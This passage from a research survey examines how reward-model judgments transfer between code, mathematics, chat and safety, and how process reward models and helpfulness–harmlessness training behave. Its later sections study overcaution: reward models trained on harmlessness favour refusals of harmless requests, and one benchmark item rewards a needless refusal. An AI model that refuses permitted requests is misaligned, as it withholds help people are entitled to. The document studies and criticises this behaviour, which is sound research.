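There are no published RM-Bench scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct without reward training, but Su and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general-purpose model of the same size and generation, to act as a judge. It scored 85.1% in safety, 60.0% in mathematics and 50.2% in code. If the coding model would score similarly, the backbone accounts for about 35 of the 40 points by which AceCodeRM-7B exceeds chance in safety.

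The remaining five-point difference in safety is within the error of this estimate. The other 7-billion-parameter backbone in the same comparison scored 78.3% in safety, so backbones of equal size can differ by more than five points. Prompting a model for a verdict may also understate how well it could judge with a scoring head. The 17-point difference in code is more likely to come from the training, although a backbone specialized in programming would probably have started above 50.2%. The five-point difference in mathematics is similar to CodeScaler's gain but is no more certain than the one in safety.

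Results from a larger version of AceCodeRM also suggest that the backbone matters a good deal. Both versions are code reward models, but AceCodeRM-32B scored 73.7% in chat, seven points more than the 7-billion-parameter version. It also gained about five points in both mathematics and code and lost two in safety. The backbone matters within code as well. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the Qwen backbone with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward model picked a correct program from 16 candidates 41.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.7% for the Qwen version.

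A small reward model trained on broad preference data can still match a much larger code specialist. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, before Zhu and colleagues trained it on code, scored 72.3% on the code portion of RM-Bench. AceCodeRM-32B, a code specialist about 19 times larger, scored 72.1%. The Skywork model has a newer backbone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that a specialist isn't necessarily better in its own domain when the test differs from its training set.

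### Training on chat or safety alone

In an older study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) came closest to a full comparison of training sources. They trained separate reward models on four preference datasets, using backbones of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested each model on RewardBench. Two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and LMSYS, consist largely of general requests to an assistant. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and HH-RLHF combines helpfulness with harmlessness.

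UltraFeedback gave the best results in Chat, PKU-SafeRLHF in Safety and HH-RLHF in Reasoning, which consists of code and mathematics. More data often didn't help. In one comparison, apparently on safety, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. This suggests that relevant data helped more than a larger amount of data from elsewhere, and that transfer between the datasets was limited.

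The study provides much less evidence on transfer from chat or safety to code and mathematics. Shen and colleagues show the category scores in graphs, without exact values. They also acknowledge that most of their models were too weak in Reasoning for a proper comparison, so HH-RLHF's lead there is hard to interpret. The human-written solutions in RewardBench's mathematics pairs make it harder still, because they can give away the right answer. A modern backbone might give quite different results.

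There is slightly more evidence on chat as a target domain. When Su and colleagues trained their DeepSeek backbone on mathematics, code and safety together, its accuracy on RM-Bench's chat prompts with matched styles went from 59.4% to 58.1%. That difference is negligible with so few prompts, so the training apparently did not help the model detect factual errors in chat.

Training can also make a judge worse at easy chat comparisons. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) describes a 70-billion-parameter judge that, after training on synthetic pairs, improved in RewardBench's Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning categories but declined in Chat. The paper suggests that the training pairs were mostly difficult. If so, the decline came from a mismatch in difficulty, which a transfer matrix arranged by domain wouldn't show.

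### The transfer matrix so far

The table below lists the single-domain results. Where two figures appear, they are the accuracy before and after training on that domain. "No baseline" means only the accuracy after training exists.

| Training data | Starting point | Test | Chat (%) | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 25,000 pairs | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model | RewardBench | Empty | 86.8 → 91.6 | 86.6 → 96.4 | 71.9 → 68.9 |
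| Mathematics, 25,000 pairs | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model | Mean of four tests per domain | Empty | 62.9 → 68.6 | 73.7 → 83.9 | 59.9 → 56.3 |
| Code, 52,574 pairs plus mismatched programs | Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7B), a generalist reward model | RM-Bench | 69.6 → 74.4 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| The same code data | Skywork-Reward-V2 (4B), a generalist reward model | RM-Bench | 78.2 → 80.4 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 95.7 → 95.8 |
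| The same code data | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), a generalist reward model | RM-Bench | 80.6 → 83.0 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 |
| Code, about 300,000 pairs | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a language model | RM-Bench | 66.7, no baseline | 66.9, no baseline | 65.3, no baseline | 89.9, no baseline |
| Chat only | Llama 2 7B and smaller language models | RewardBench | Graph only | Graph only | Graph only | Graph only |
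| Safety only | Llama 2 7B and smaller language models | RewardBench | Graph only | Graph only | Graph only | Graph only |

The strongest evidence of transfer is from mathematics to code. Training a language model on mathematics, with no earlier reward training, improved its judgments of code on RewardBench and in the four-test average, and the gain was a substantial fraction of the gain from training on code. Training on code probably also improves judgments of mathematics, but the clearest evidence comes from models that were already generalists. Neither mathematics nor code training has clearly improved judgments of safety, and mathematics training may have made them worse.

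The chat column has no figure for mathematics-only training, and its only before-and-after figures come from the generalist Skywork models. The last two rows have no numerical results at all, which is a larger gap. Filling them by assuming that transfer works equally well in both directions would be risky. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a marked asymmetry in reinforcement learning for language models that write answers. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with automatic checks did, but training with automatic checks brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks.

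Some of the missing figures would take little work to obtain. Su and colleagues have already trained a code specialist and a safety specialist on each of two modern backbones, but they report each specialist's accuracy only in its own domain. Running the safety specialists on the existing code and mathematics tests would show how safety training affects accuracy in those domains.

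## Does checking mathematical steps carry over to code and other reasoning?

The experiments above trained reward models to compare whole responses. A process reward model instead judges a solution one step at a time, and most public ones were trained only on mathematics. Checking that a step follows from earlier ones seems like a general skill, so it might transfer better than a preference between finished answers. So far, mathematics-trained models have helped choose among candidate programs and answer physics and chemistry questions, but have made almost no difference in law or philosophy.

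### How a process reward model learns to score steps

The training data consists of problems with worked solutions, split into steps, and a label for each step: 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, describe the usual method. They add a scoring head, as for a scalar reward model, but take a score after every step instead of only at the end. The score pₜ is the model's estimate of the probability that step t is correct, given the problem and all the steps so far. Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy over the N labeled steps:

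loss = −(1/N) Σ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

where yₜ is the label. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss gives each score its own target, so a 0.9 should mean roughly the same thing on any problem that resembles the training data.

Labeling the steps is the difficult part. For PRM800K, the best-known dataset, human annotators rated about 800,000 steps as good, neutral or bad. Math-Shepherd avoids human annotation by cutting a solution off after a given step, having a language model finish it several times, and recording how often it reaches the right answer. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that this measures a step's usefulness rather than its correctness. A wrong step can get a good label if the language model often recovers from it. Another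 option is to ask a language model to find the first error. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, note that human labels are expensive, labels from repeated completions are noisy, and a language model's labels can change with the wording of its prompt.

### From step scores to an answer

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for combining a solution's step scores: taking the minimum, the last score or the average. It then uses the combined scores in weighted majority voting. The language model samples several solutions, and each solution's combined score is added to the total for its final answer. The method selects the answer with the largest total. Ordinary majority voting gives every solution a weight of 1.

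The table below shows five invented solutions to one problem.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 12 |
| B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 12 |
| C | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 12 |
| D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 15 |
| E | 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 15 |

Ordinary voting returns 12, by three votes to two. With the minimum score as the weight, 12 gets 0.7 and 15 gets 1.3, so the answer changes to 15. With the last score, 12 wins by 2.4 to 1.5, and with the average, by 1.90 to 1.53. Solutions A, B and C each have a doubtful second step, but only using the minimum lowers their weight enough to change the result. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum worked best overall.

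If a process reward model can't tell good solutions from bad ones, it will give them all similar weights, and weighted voting will return much the same answers as majority voting. But in best-of-N selection, uninformative scores make the choice close to random. So if weighted voting does no better than majority voting, the scores contributed nothing, and they could do harm in best-of-N selection.

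### Choosing programs

Chen and colleagues trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Other language models wrote several programs for each problem, and each reward model chose one by best-of-N selection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four programming benchmarks.

| Programs written by | Chosen by | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
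|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct (8 samples) | Majority vote | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| | Mathematics-trained | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| | Code-trained | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (8 samples) | Majority vote | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
| | Mathematics-trained | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
| | Code-trained | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
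| QwQ-32B-Preview (4 samples) | Majority vote | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| | Mathematics-trained | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| | Code-trained | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

The mathematics-trained model led in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and trailed in two, with an average lead of 0.9 points. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the gap between 86.0 and 84.2 is three problems. Chen and colleagues reasonably call the two models comparable.

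However, a code-trained model with cleaner labels might have beaten the mathematics-trained model. The mathematics data, from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, included human labels, and Chen and colleagues kept only the steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For code, language models wrote the solutions and labeled the steps, apparently without the same filter. In their mathematics tests, the filtered data gave better results than the same amount of either original dataset. *FunPRM* (2026) also treats machine labels for code as provisional. It counts each function in a program as a step, starts with labels from repeated completions, and corrects them during training.

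There is also no result for the backbone without step training. A 72-billion-parameter model already has a lot of programming knowledge, and if both process reward models' scores depended mainly on it, they would perform similarly whatever their training steps were about. Majority voting is a poor substitute for this baseline, since correct programs rarely match each other closely enough for a majority. With the smallest program-generating model, voting improved on a single sample by only 0.4 points on HumanEval+.

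An older experiment, in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), found less consistent transfer. It compared reward models trained on mathematics, code and chat, with step labels for mathematics only, with models that had no step labels. The step labels always helped on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. At 9 billion parameters they also helped on LiveCodeBench but hurt on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At 32 billion parameters they hurt on LiveCodeBench and helped on GPQA.

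### What the chosen responses have in common

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their mathematics-trained model favours the same kind of reasoning in both domains. They fed responses to a reference language model F and calculated, for each of its weights θᵢ,

Aᵢ = | θᵢ · ∂F/∂θᵢ |

A large value means that the output for this response is sensitive to that weight. The researchers measured how similar the pattern of values across all the weights was for mathematics and code responses. The similarity was 26.75 for responses in general, about 29 when the process reward model had chosen the responses in only one domain, and 30.95 when it had chosen them in both.

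The paper concludes that the model prefers responses with similar underlying patterns, for example by giving higher scores to responses that stop to rethink an earlier step. This preference could reflect real transfer, because correct solutions may resemble each other and a good judge would choose them. It could equally be a shortcut, if the model rewards visible rethinking whether or not it helps. Comparing the chosen responses with correct ones that the model passed over would help distinguish these explanations. The measurement also doesn't show that the patterns are familiar from training, since it compares the chosen responses with each other and not with the training data.

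### Guiding a language model while it writes Python

In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used a mathematics process reward model to score unfinished Python programs from diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. Their system develops 16 candidates in parallel and periodically resamples them, copying those with high weights and dropping some with low weights. In this test, the weights came from the average step score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They chose a mathematics model partly because they found no process reward model for code that met their licensing and task requirements.

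Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 42.7% on HumanEval and from 42.7% to 41.5% on MBPP when the paper's own method, which keeps more varied candidates, replaced standard resampling. The mathematics model supplied the weights under both methods, so these falls don't show that it did harm. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate rose by 4.3 points on HumanEval and 2.3 points on MBPP. But the final choice depended on the language model's own confidence, which tends to undervalue the extra candidates the new method keeps.

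Measuring the effect of the mathematics model requires runs without it. The paper has such runs for two language models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, but doesn't specify which of them produced the Python results above. If it was LLaDA-1.5, adding the mathematics model raised accuracy by 0.6 to 6.7 points in all four comparisons, but if it was Dream-7B, accuracy on MBPP fell by about 17 points. LLaDA-1.5 seems more likely, since it scored about 41% on MBPP without the mathematics model, but the experiment is weak evidence whichever model was used.

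### Law, philosophy and the sciences

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics process reward models on subjects much further from mathematics. They used about 150 multiple-choice questions from each of the 14 fields in MMLU-Pro, a college-level benchmark, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the solutions. The table shows accuracy with ordinary majority voting over 16 samples per question, and the points gained when each process reward model is used to weight the votes. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were trained on PRM800K. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K trained further on all 14 fields.

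| Field (16 samples) | Majority vote (%) | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
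| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |

The two mathematics models bring only small gains outside mathematics, physics and chemistry. Even the 2.00-point gain in chemistry amounts to only three questions, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. The computer science result is surprising given the study by Chen and colleagues, although answering multiple-choice questions differs from writing programs.

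The paper's abstract reports different figures for law, with gains of 7.9 points for VersaPRM and 1.3 for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, but doesn't state the number of samples. In the detailed results at 16 samples, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gains 0.35 points and a model trained on Math-Shepherd gains 1.31, so the abstract probably attributes the 1.3 figure to the wrong model.

To make the training data for VersaPRM, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. A larger Llama model, which could see the correct answer, then looked for the first bad step in each solution, producing 84,098 labeled solutions. In a manual check, the researchers agreed with 83% of the "all correct" verdicts and 70% of the "contains an error" verdicts. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labeling prompt, agreement with the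 "all correct" verdicts fell to 7%. The quality of machine labels can evidently depend heavily on the prompt, which is another reason for caution about the code labels in the study by Chen and colleagues.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the range of subjects or from practice with MMLU-Pro's question format. They trained one model on the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all fields. The model trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the range of subjects seems to matter.

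Another version was trained from an ordinary Llama model instead of LlamaPRM800K. It did worse in mathematics but about as well in the other fields, so earlier training on mathematical steps made little difference in those fields once the model had training data from them.

VersaPRM's results show that a process reward model can learn to judge legal reasoning if it trains on legal examples. They don't show that VersaPRM transfers to new fields, because it trained on all 14 fields in the test.

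### Finding the first error

A process reward model can help pick the right answer without locating the errors in the other solutions. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, in which a model must identify the first wrong step or confirm that there isn't one. Human annotators labeled 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero.

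Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a stronger model than the similarly named one above, scored 73.5 on an existing mathematics benchmark but averaged 26.5 over the nine new fields. Part of this drop occurred because the new test is harder. Its solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in the mathematics benchmark, which gives a model more chances to pick the wrong step. Language models without step training also do worse on the new fields. Qwen3-8B, prompted to find errors, fell from 59.3 to 34.5. But it scored 14 points below the process reward model in mathematics and 8 points above it in the new fields, so difficulty can't fully explain the process reward model's drop. The best result on the new fields was 64.4, from the general-purpose model Gemini-3.8-flash when it reasoned at length before answering.

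VersaPRM averaged 34.1. It beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 36 points in abductive reasoning (inferring the most likely cause of an observation), although it had not trained on that field. In chemistry, it scored 22.4 to the mathematics model's 32.5, even though it had trained on chemistry and was good at choosing chemistry answers. Its Llama backbone may be worse at checking calculations, and calculation mistakes made up nearly half of the chemistry errors in this test.

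### Why does mathematics help in some fields but not others?

One possible reason is that programs, physics derivations and proofs share a formal structure, in which each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. Pisano and Navigli's experiments give this some support. They generated nearly a million steps from planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, where software can check whether each action is allowed and whether it belongs to a shortest plan. Adding these steps to PRM800K raised the average F1 on five non-mathematical fields, including biology and medicine, from 27.6 to 33.5. However, they had no control that added the same amount of another kind of data. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 symbolic reasoning examples raised F1 in mathematics from 4.1 to 19.2. The final score is still very low, and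 some of the gain may come from the model learning to report errors at all.

Checking mathematical steps may carry over best to fields that share mathematics' calculation, rather than its logic. In LSR-Ben, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 34.6 in physics and 32.5 in chemistry, where calculation errors were common, but only 22.9 in biology and 20.1 in computer science, where they were rare. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this order, since Gemini scored highest in computer science and lowest in chemistry among the four sciences. But the best process reward models missed 55% of calculation errors, compared with 51% of logical errors, so they aren't especially good at checking arithmetic outside mathematics.

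A similar solution format explains transfer less well. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, the same language model wrote every solution in the same step-by-step layout, yet the gains from mathematics models ranged from almost nothing to nearly five points. A shared format may be necessary for transfer, but it isn't enough.

The backbone's knowledge probably matters more. A model has to know some contract law to reject a false claim about it, and labels on algebra won't teach it any. Sun and colleagues found that the four best process reward models missed 67% of errors that came from incorrect outside knowledge, while the four best general language models missed 29%. Increasing the size of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 5 points in mathematics but 11 points on average in the other fields. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues also got worse results when they replaced their Llama-based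 starting model with one built on a mathematics-focused Qwen model, which they attribute to the replacement's weaker general knowledge.

Differences between the backbone models could reconcile the two main studies. Chen and colleagues used a general-purpose backbone with 72 billion parameters, whose training presumably covered plenty of programming. The process reward models that failed in law had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM had a backbone specialized in mathematics. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody has tested the large mathematics-trained model on law or compared it with a small one on the same programming problems.

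Label quality affects results in every field. When Pisano and Navigli trained the same backbone on each dataset, the average F1 outside mathematics was 27.6 with PRM800K and 4.6 with Math-Shepherd. The Math-Shepherd model approved nearly all steps, right or wrong, as we might expect from labels that count recoverable errors as correct. This would make it much worse at finding the first error but would matter much less in weighted voting, which depends only on relative scores. Labels for individual steps may not be essential. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a model trained on the VersaPRM data with one label per solution reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on every step label.

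But label quality can't explain why a mathematics-trained model does better in physics than in law, because the model learned from the same labels in both cases. VersaPRM also gained far more in law than the mathematics-trained model, although Zeng, Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about 75% of its training solutions have correct labels, compared with about 80% for PRM800K. In fields that depend on specialist knowledge, labels on the right subject were more useful than slightly more accurate labels on mathematics.

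## Do judgments of helpfulness and of harmlessness transfer to each other?

Helpfulness and harmlessness can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. A helpful response gives users what they asked for, while the response least likely to do harm is often a refusal. This makes the two harder to combine than judgments of code and mathematics. A working program and a valid proof are good answers for similar reasons, so learning to judge one may help with the other.

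*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives the example of a harmless request involving an email. A reward model trained on helpfulness scored a response that supplied the information above a refusal. One trained on harmlessness scored the refusal higher, apparently because it treated the request as a violation of privacy. The informative response was the better one here, but a refusal would have been better if the user had asked how to break into a stranger's email account.

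### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported this conflict in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two sets of conversations between crowdworkers and language models. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which became the rejected response in training.

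The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one set scored far below chance on the other. Mixing the sets largely solved this, especially for large models, which were less sensitive to the exact proportions. The researchers also raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

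Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at the first step. The conflict seems fairly specific to these two standards, because adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce accuracy on either the summaries or the original data.

For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the worse reply, so the data shows what to avoid but has few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that tries to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues note that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score. Harmlessness in this dataset may therefore be little more than a preference for refusing.

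### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova used the public version of this data, HH-RLHF, for a more detailed study. They trained scalar reward models on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part or both. They used six backbones of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three from the GPT-2 family and three from the newer SmolLM2 family. They trained each backbone on each of the three datasets with three random seeds, which gave 54 models.

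The table shows average accuracy on some of their tests. The AlpacaEval pairs come from RewardBench's Chat category. LLMBar, a test of instruction following, supplies most of the Chat Hard pairs, including the adversarial ones with misleading wrong responses. XSTest supplies RewardBench's harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and also includes harmful prompts.

| Test (accuracy in %) | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed | Chance |
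|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 50 |
| AlpacaEval, equal average length | 37.5 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 50 |
| LLMBar, natural | 44.4 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 50 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (similar prompt) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 50 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 26.3 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 25 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 | 50 |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 | 50 |
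| RewardBench, dangerous requests | 95.8 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 50 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 69.7 | 11.1 | 33.4 | 25 |

The helpful-only models almost never scored a refusal above an answer to a dangerous request. The harmless-only models nearly always did, but they also scored refusals above answers for about 94% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

### What accuracy far below chance means

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to a test would score about 50% on pairs, as all three kinds of model did on RM-Bench's chat prompts.

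The harmless-only models' accuracy of 17.8% is far below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing every verdict would raise it to 82.2%, close to the helpful-only models' 87.4%. The harmless-only models' scores therefore contain a lot of information about which response is better, but with the wrong sign. On ordinary requests, whatever they learned to reward usually goes with the worse response. This is a worse failure than not transferring at all, and more data of the same kind would probably not fix it.

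On XSTest, a reward model should prefer refusals to harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. A model that scores the refusal higher with the same probability p on every prompt will be right on a share p of the harmful prompts and 1 − p of the harmless ones, so its two accuracies will average 50%. The harmless-only models average 52.2% and the helpful-only models 51.4%, so neither kind distinguishes the two groups of prompts well, even though each scores above 90% on one of them.

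The mixed models average 75.0%, so they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but imperfectly. The pattern is the same on RM-Bench's safety prompts, where harmless-only models average 54.5%, helpful-only models 50.0% and mixed models 70.9%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed models often do worse than single-objective ones. This is true of each test taken separately, but a model that nearly always favours refusals will score very high on a test where refusing is always right.

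Some labels also favour refusals. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabeled safety questions in RewardBench 2. In one, a user asks for a script for a *Game of Thrones* episode, and the response marked as correct refuses on copyright grounds.

### Robustness, or a preference for plainer answers?

Harmless-only models outperformed helpful-only ones on every adversarial LLMBar set, averaging 64% to 74% compared with 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to responses that only look helpful.

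If so, the harmless-only models should also be good at judging whether an ordinary response follows an instruction. But they scored 44.4% on LLMBar's natural pairs, slightly below chance, and 26.3% on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, where chance is 25%. They did well mainly when the more attractive response was wrong, and badly when it was right. A general preference for short or plain answers would explain both results, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not test this explanation.

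One set of AlpacaEval pairs allows a rough check on the effect of length, because Lambert and colleagues chose pairs of language models whose responses have the same average length. The harmless-only models' accuracy was 37.5% on this set, compared with 17.8% on the easy set, which removes more than half of the shortfall from chance. Accuracy rose by 27 to 34 points for the GPT-2 models but only 2 to 16 for the SmolLM2 models, so length is probably part of the explanation, mainly for the older GPT-2 models. However, the two sets also differ in which language models wrote the responses, and equal averages don't guarantee equal lengths within each pair. Comparing the reward models' errors with the lengths of individual responses would be a better test.

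Reward models trained only on harmlessness judgments still scored below chance even when the average lengths of the replies were matched. Cautious replies may have other features, such as less detail, that these models also reward in ordinary conversations.

### How much do the mixed models retain?

To measure what survives joint training, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. Let H, S and M be the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models judge correctly. Then

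retention = |M ∩ (H ∪ S)| / |H ∪ S|

Retention is the mixed model's accuracy on items that at least one single-objective model judges correctly. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. It was high for simple comparisons, such as AlpacaEval's hard set (0.96) and refusals of offensive requests (0.87), but only 0.24 on the adversarial LLMBar set in the table. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviour but weakens more specialized judgment.

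On the safety tests, retention adds little information beyond accuracy. If one model always prefers refusals and another always prefers answers, one of the two will be right about each pair. H ∪ S then contains the whole test, and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. On the XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, the two measures are nearly equal, with retention of 0.864 and accuracy of 86.1%.

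The low retention on adversarial tests is also ambiguous. If the harmless-only models did well on those tests because they preferred plainer answers, the mixed models lost a bias that happened to help rather than a skill.

Joint training also seemed to make the models' judgments less confident, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-objective models.

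### Do the two standards compete for the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the models. For each model, they ranked the neurons in the backbone's feed-forward layers by average activation on the data for that model's own objective and selected the top 10%. They then ablated these neurons, setting their activations to zero, and tested the model again.

Ablating the selected neurons in the harmless-only models lowered accuracy by about 13 points on harmlessness tests and raised it slightly on helpfulness tests. In the helpful-only models, ablation lowered accuracy by about 7 points on helpfulness tests and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the neurons for each objective also suppress the other.

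A simpler explanation is that damaging important neurons makes the scores noisier, and noise moves any accuracy toward chance, whether it started above or below. The harmless-only models' accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest's harmful prompts and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on its harmless ones. Nearly all the large changes in the study are toward chance. The ablations show that these neurons matter for the scores, but not that they specifically suppress the other standard.

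The next experiments concern neurons that the two objectives share. The sets from the helpful-only and harmless-only models had an overlap of about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Random selection from the same layers gave 30%. The researchers ablated shared and unshared neurons separately in the mixed models:

| Neurons ablated in the mixed models | Change on harmlessness tests (points) | Change on helpfulness tests (points) |
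|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

If two sets of equal size overlap by 50%, the shared group is twice as large as either unshared group. This difference in size would account for some of the difference in effect, but probably not all of it.

Shared neurons could represent something useful to both objectives, or each objective could use them differently. To find out, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model, a method called activation patching. They scored a test +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

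Patching the shared neurons gave an average of −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. This is reasonable evidence of a conflict, since seven of the eight tests had negative averages. The average on helpfulness tests was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so there is almost no evidence that the same conflict affects ordinary conversations.

The selected neurons were concentrated in the later layers. The two kinds of model may therefore represent a request and a refusal in much the same way but turn those representations into opposite scores in those layers, though patching doesn't test this directly.

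### Do larger reward models have the same problem?

These experiments used small backbones, some from 2019, and a single preference dataset. The dataset is still widely used, with more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, according to Tanwar and Atanasova. But the models performed poorly at judging many tasks, and their conflicts may partly reflect a lack of capacity.

The study's results suggest that model size affects how well mixed training works. On held-out HH-RLHF data, the smallest SmolLM2 mixed model scored 6.1 points below the average of its two single-objective counterparts. The gap was 4.0 points for the middle size and 1.0 for the largest. The GPT-2 models had gaps of 3.5 to 5.9 points with no clear trend. The SmolLM2 results match Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models combine the two standards more easily.

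However, larger models still showed reversed transfer when trained on only one standard. The largest SmolLM2 model trained only on harmlessness was right on 4.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8.3% for the smallest.

Larger general-purpose reward models can meet both standards fairly well. In the 2024 RewardBench results, an 8-billion-parameter model, pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B, scored 96.1% on XSTest's harmful prompts and 96.4% on its harmless ones. Lambert and colleagues attribute such results to training on safety data.

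Two versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model, give an idea of how much this data matters. Its developers trained both on preference pairs with a method that also lets the model score responses. According to Lambert and colleagues, the versions differ only in how the data was filtered, and the second version's data had no refusals. The second version scored 61.0% on Safety, compared with 74.3% for the first, but 95.3% on Chat, compared with 91.6%. The two were almost equal on harmless XSTest prompts, at 97.6% and 96.8%. Keeping refusals in the data thus improved judgments of harmful requests while barely increasing the preference for needless refusals.

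### Separate scorers for helpfulness and harm

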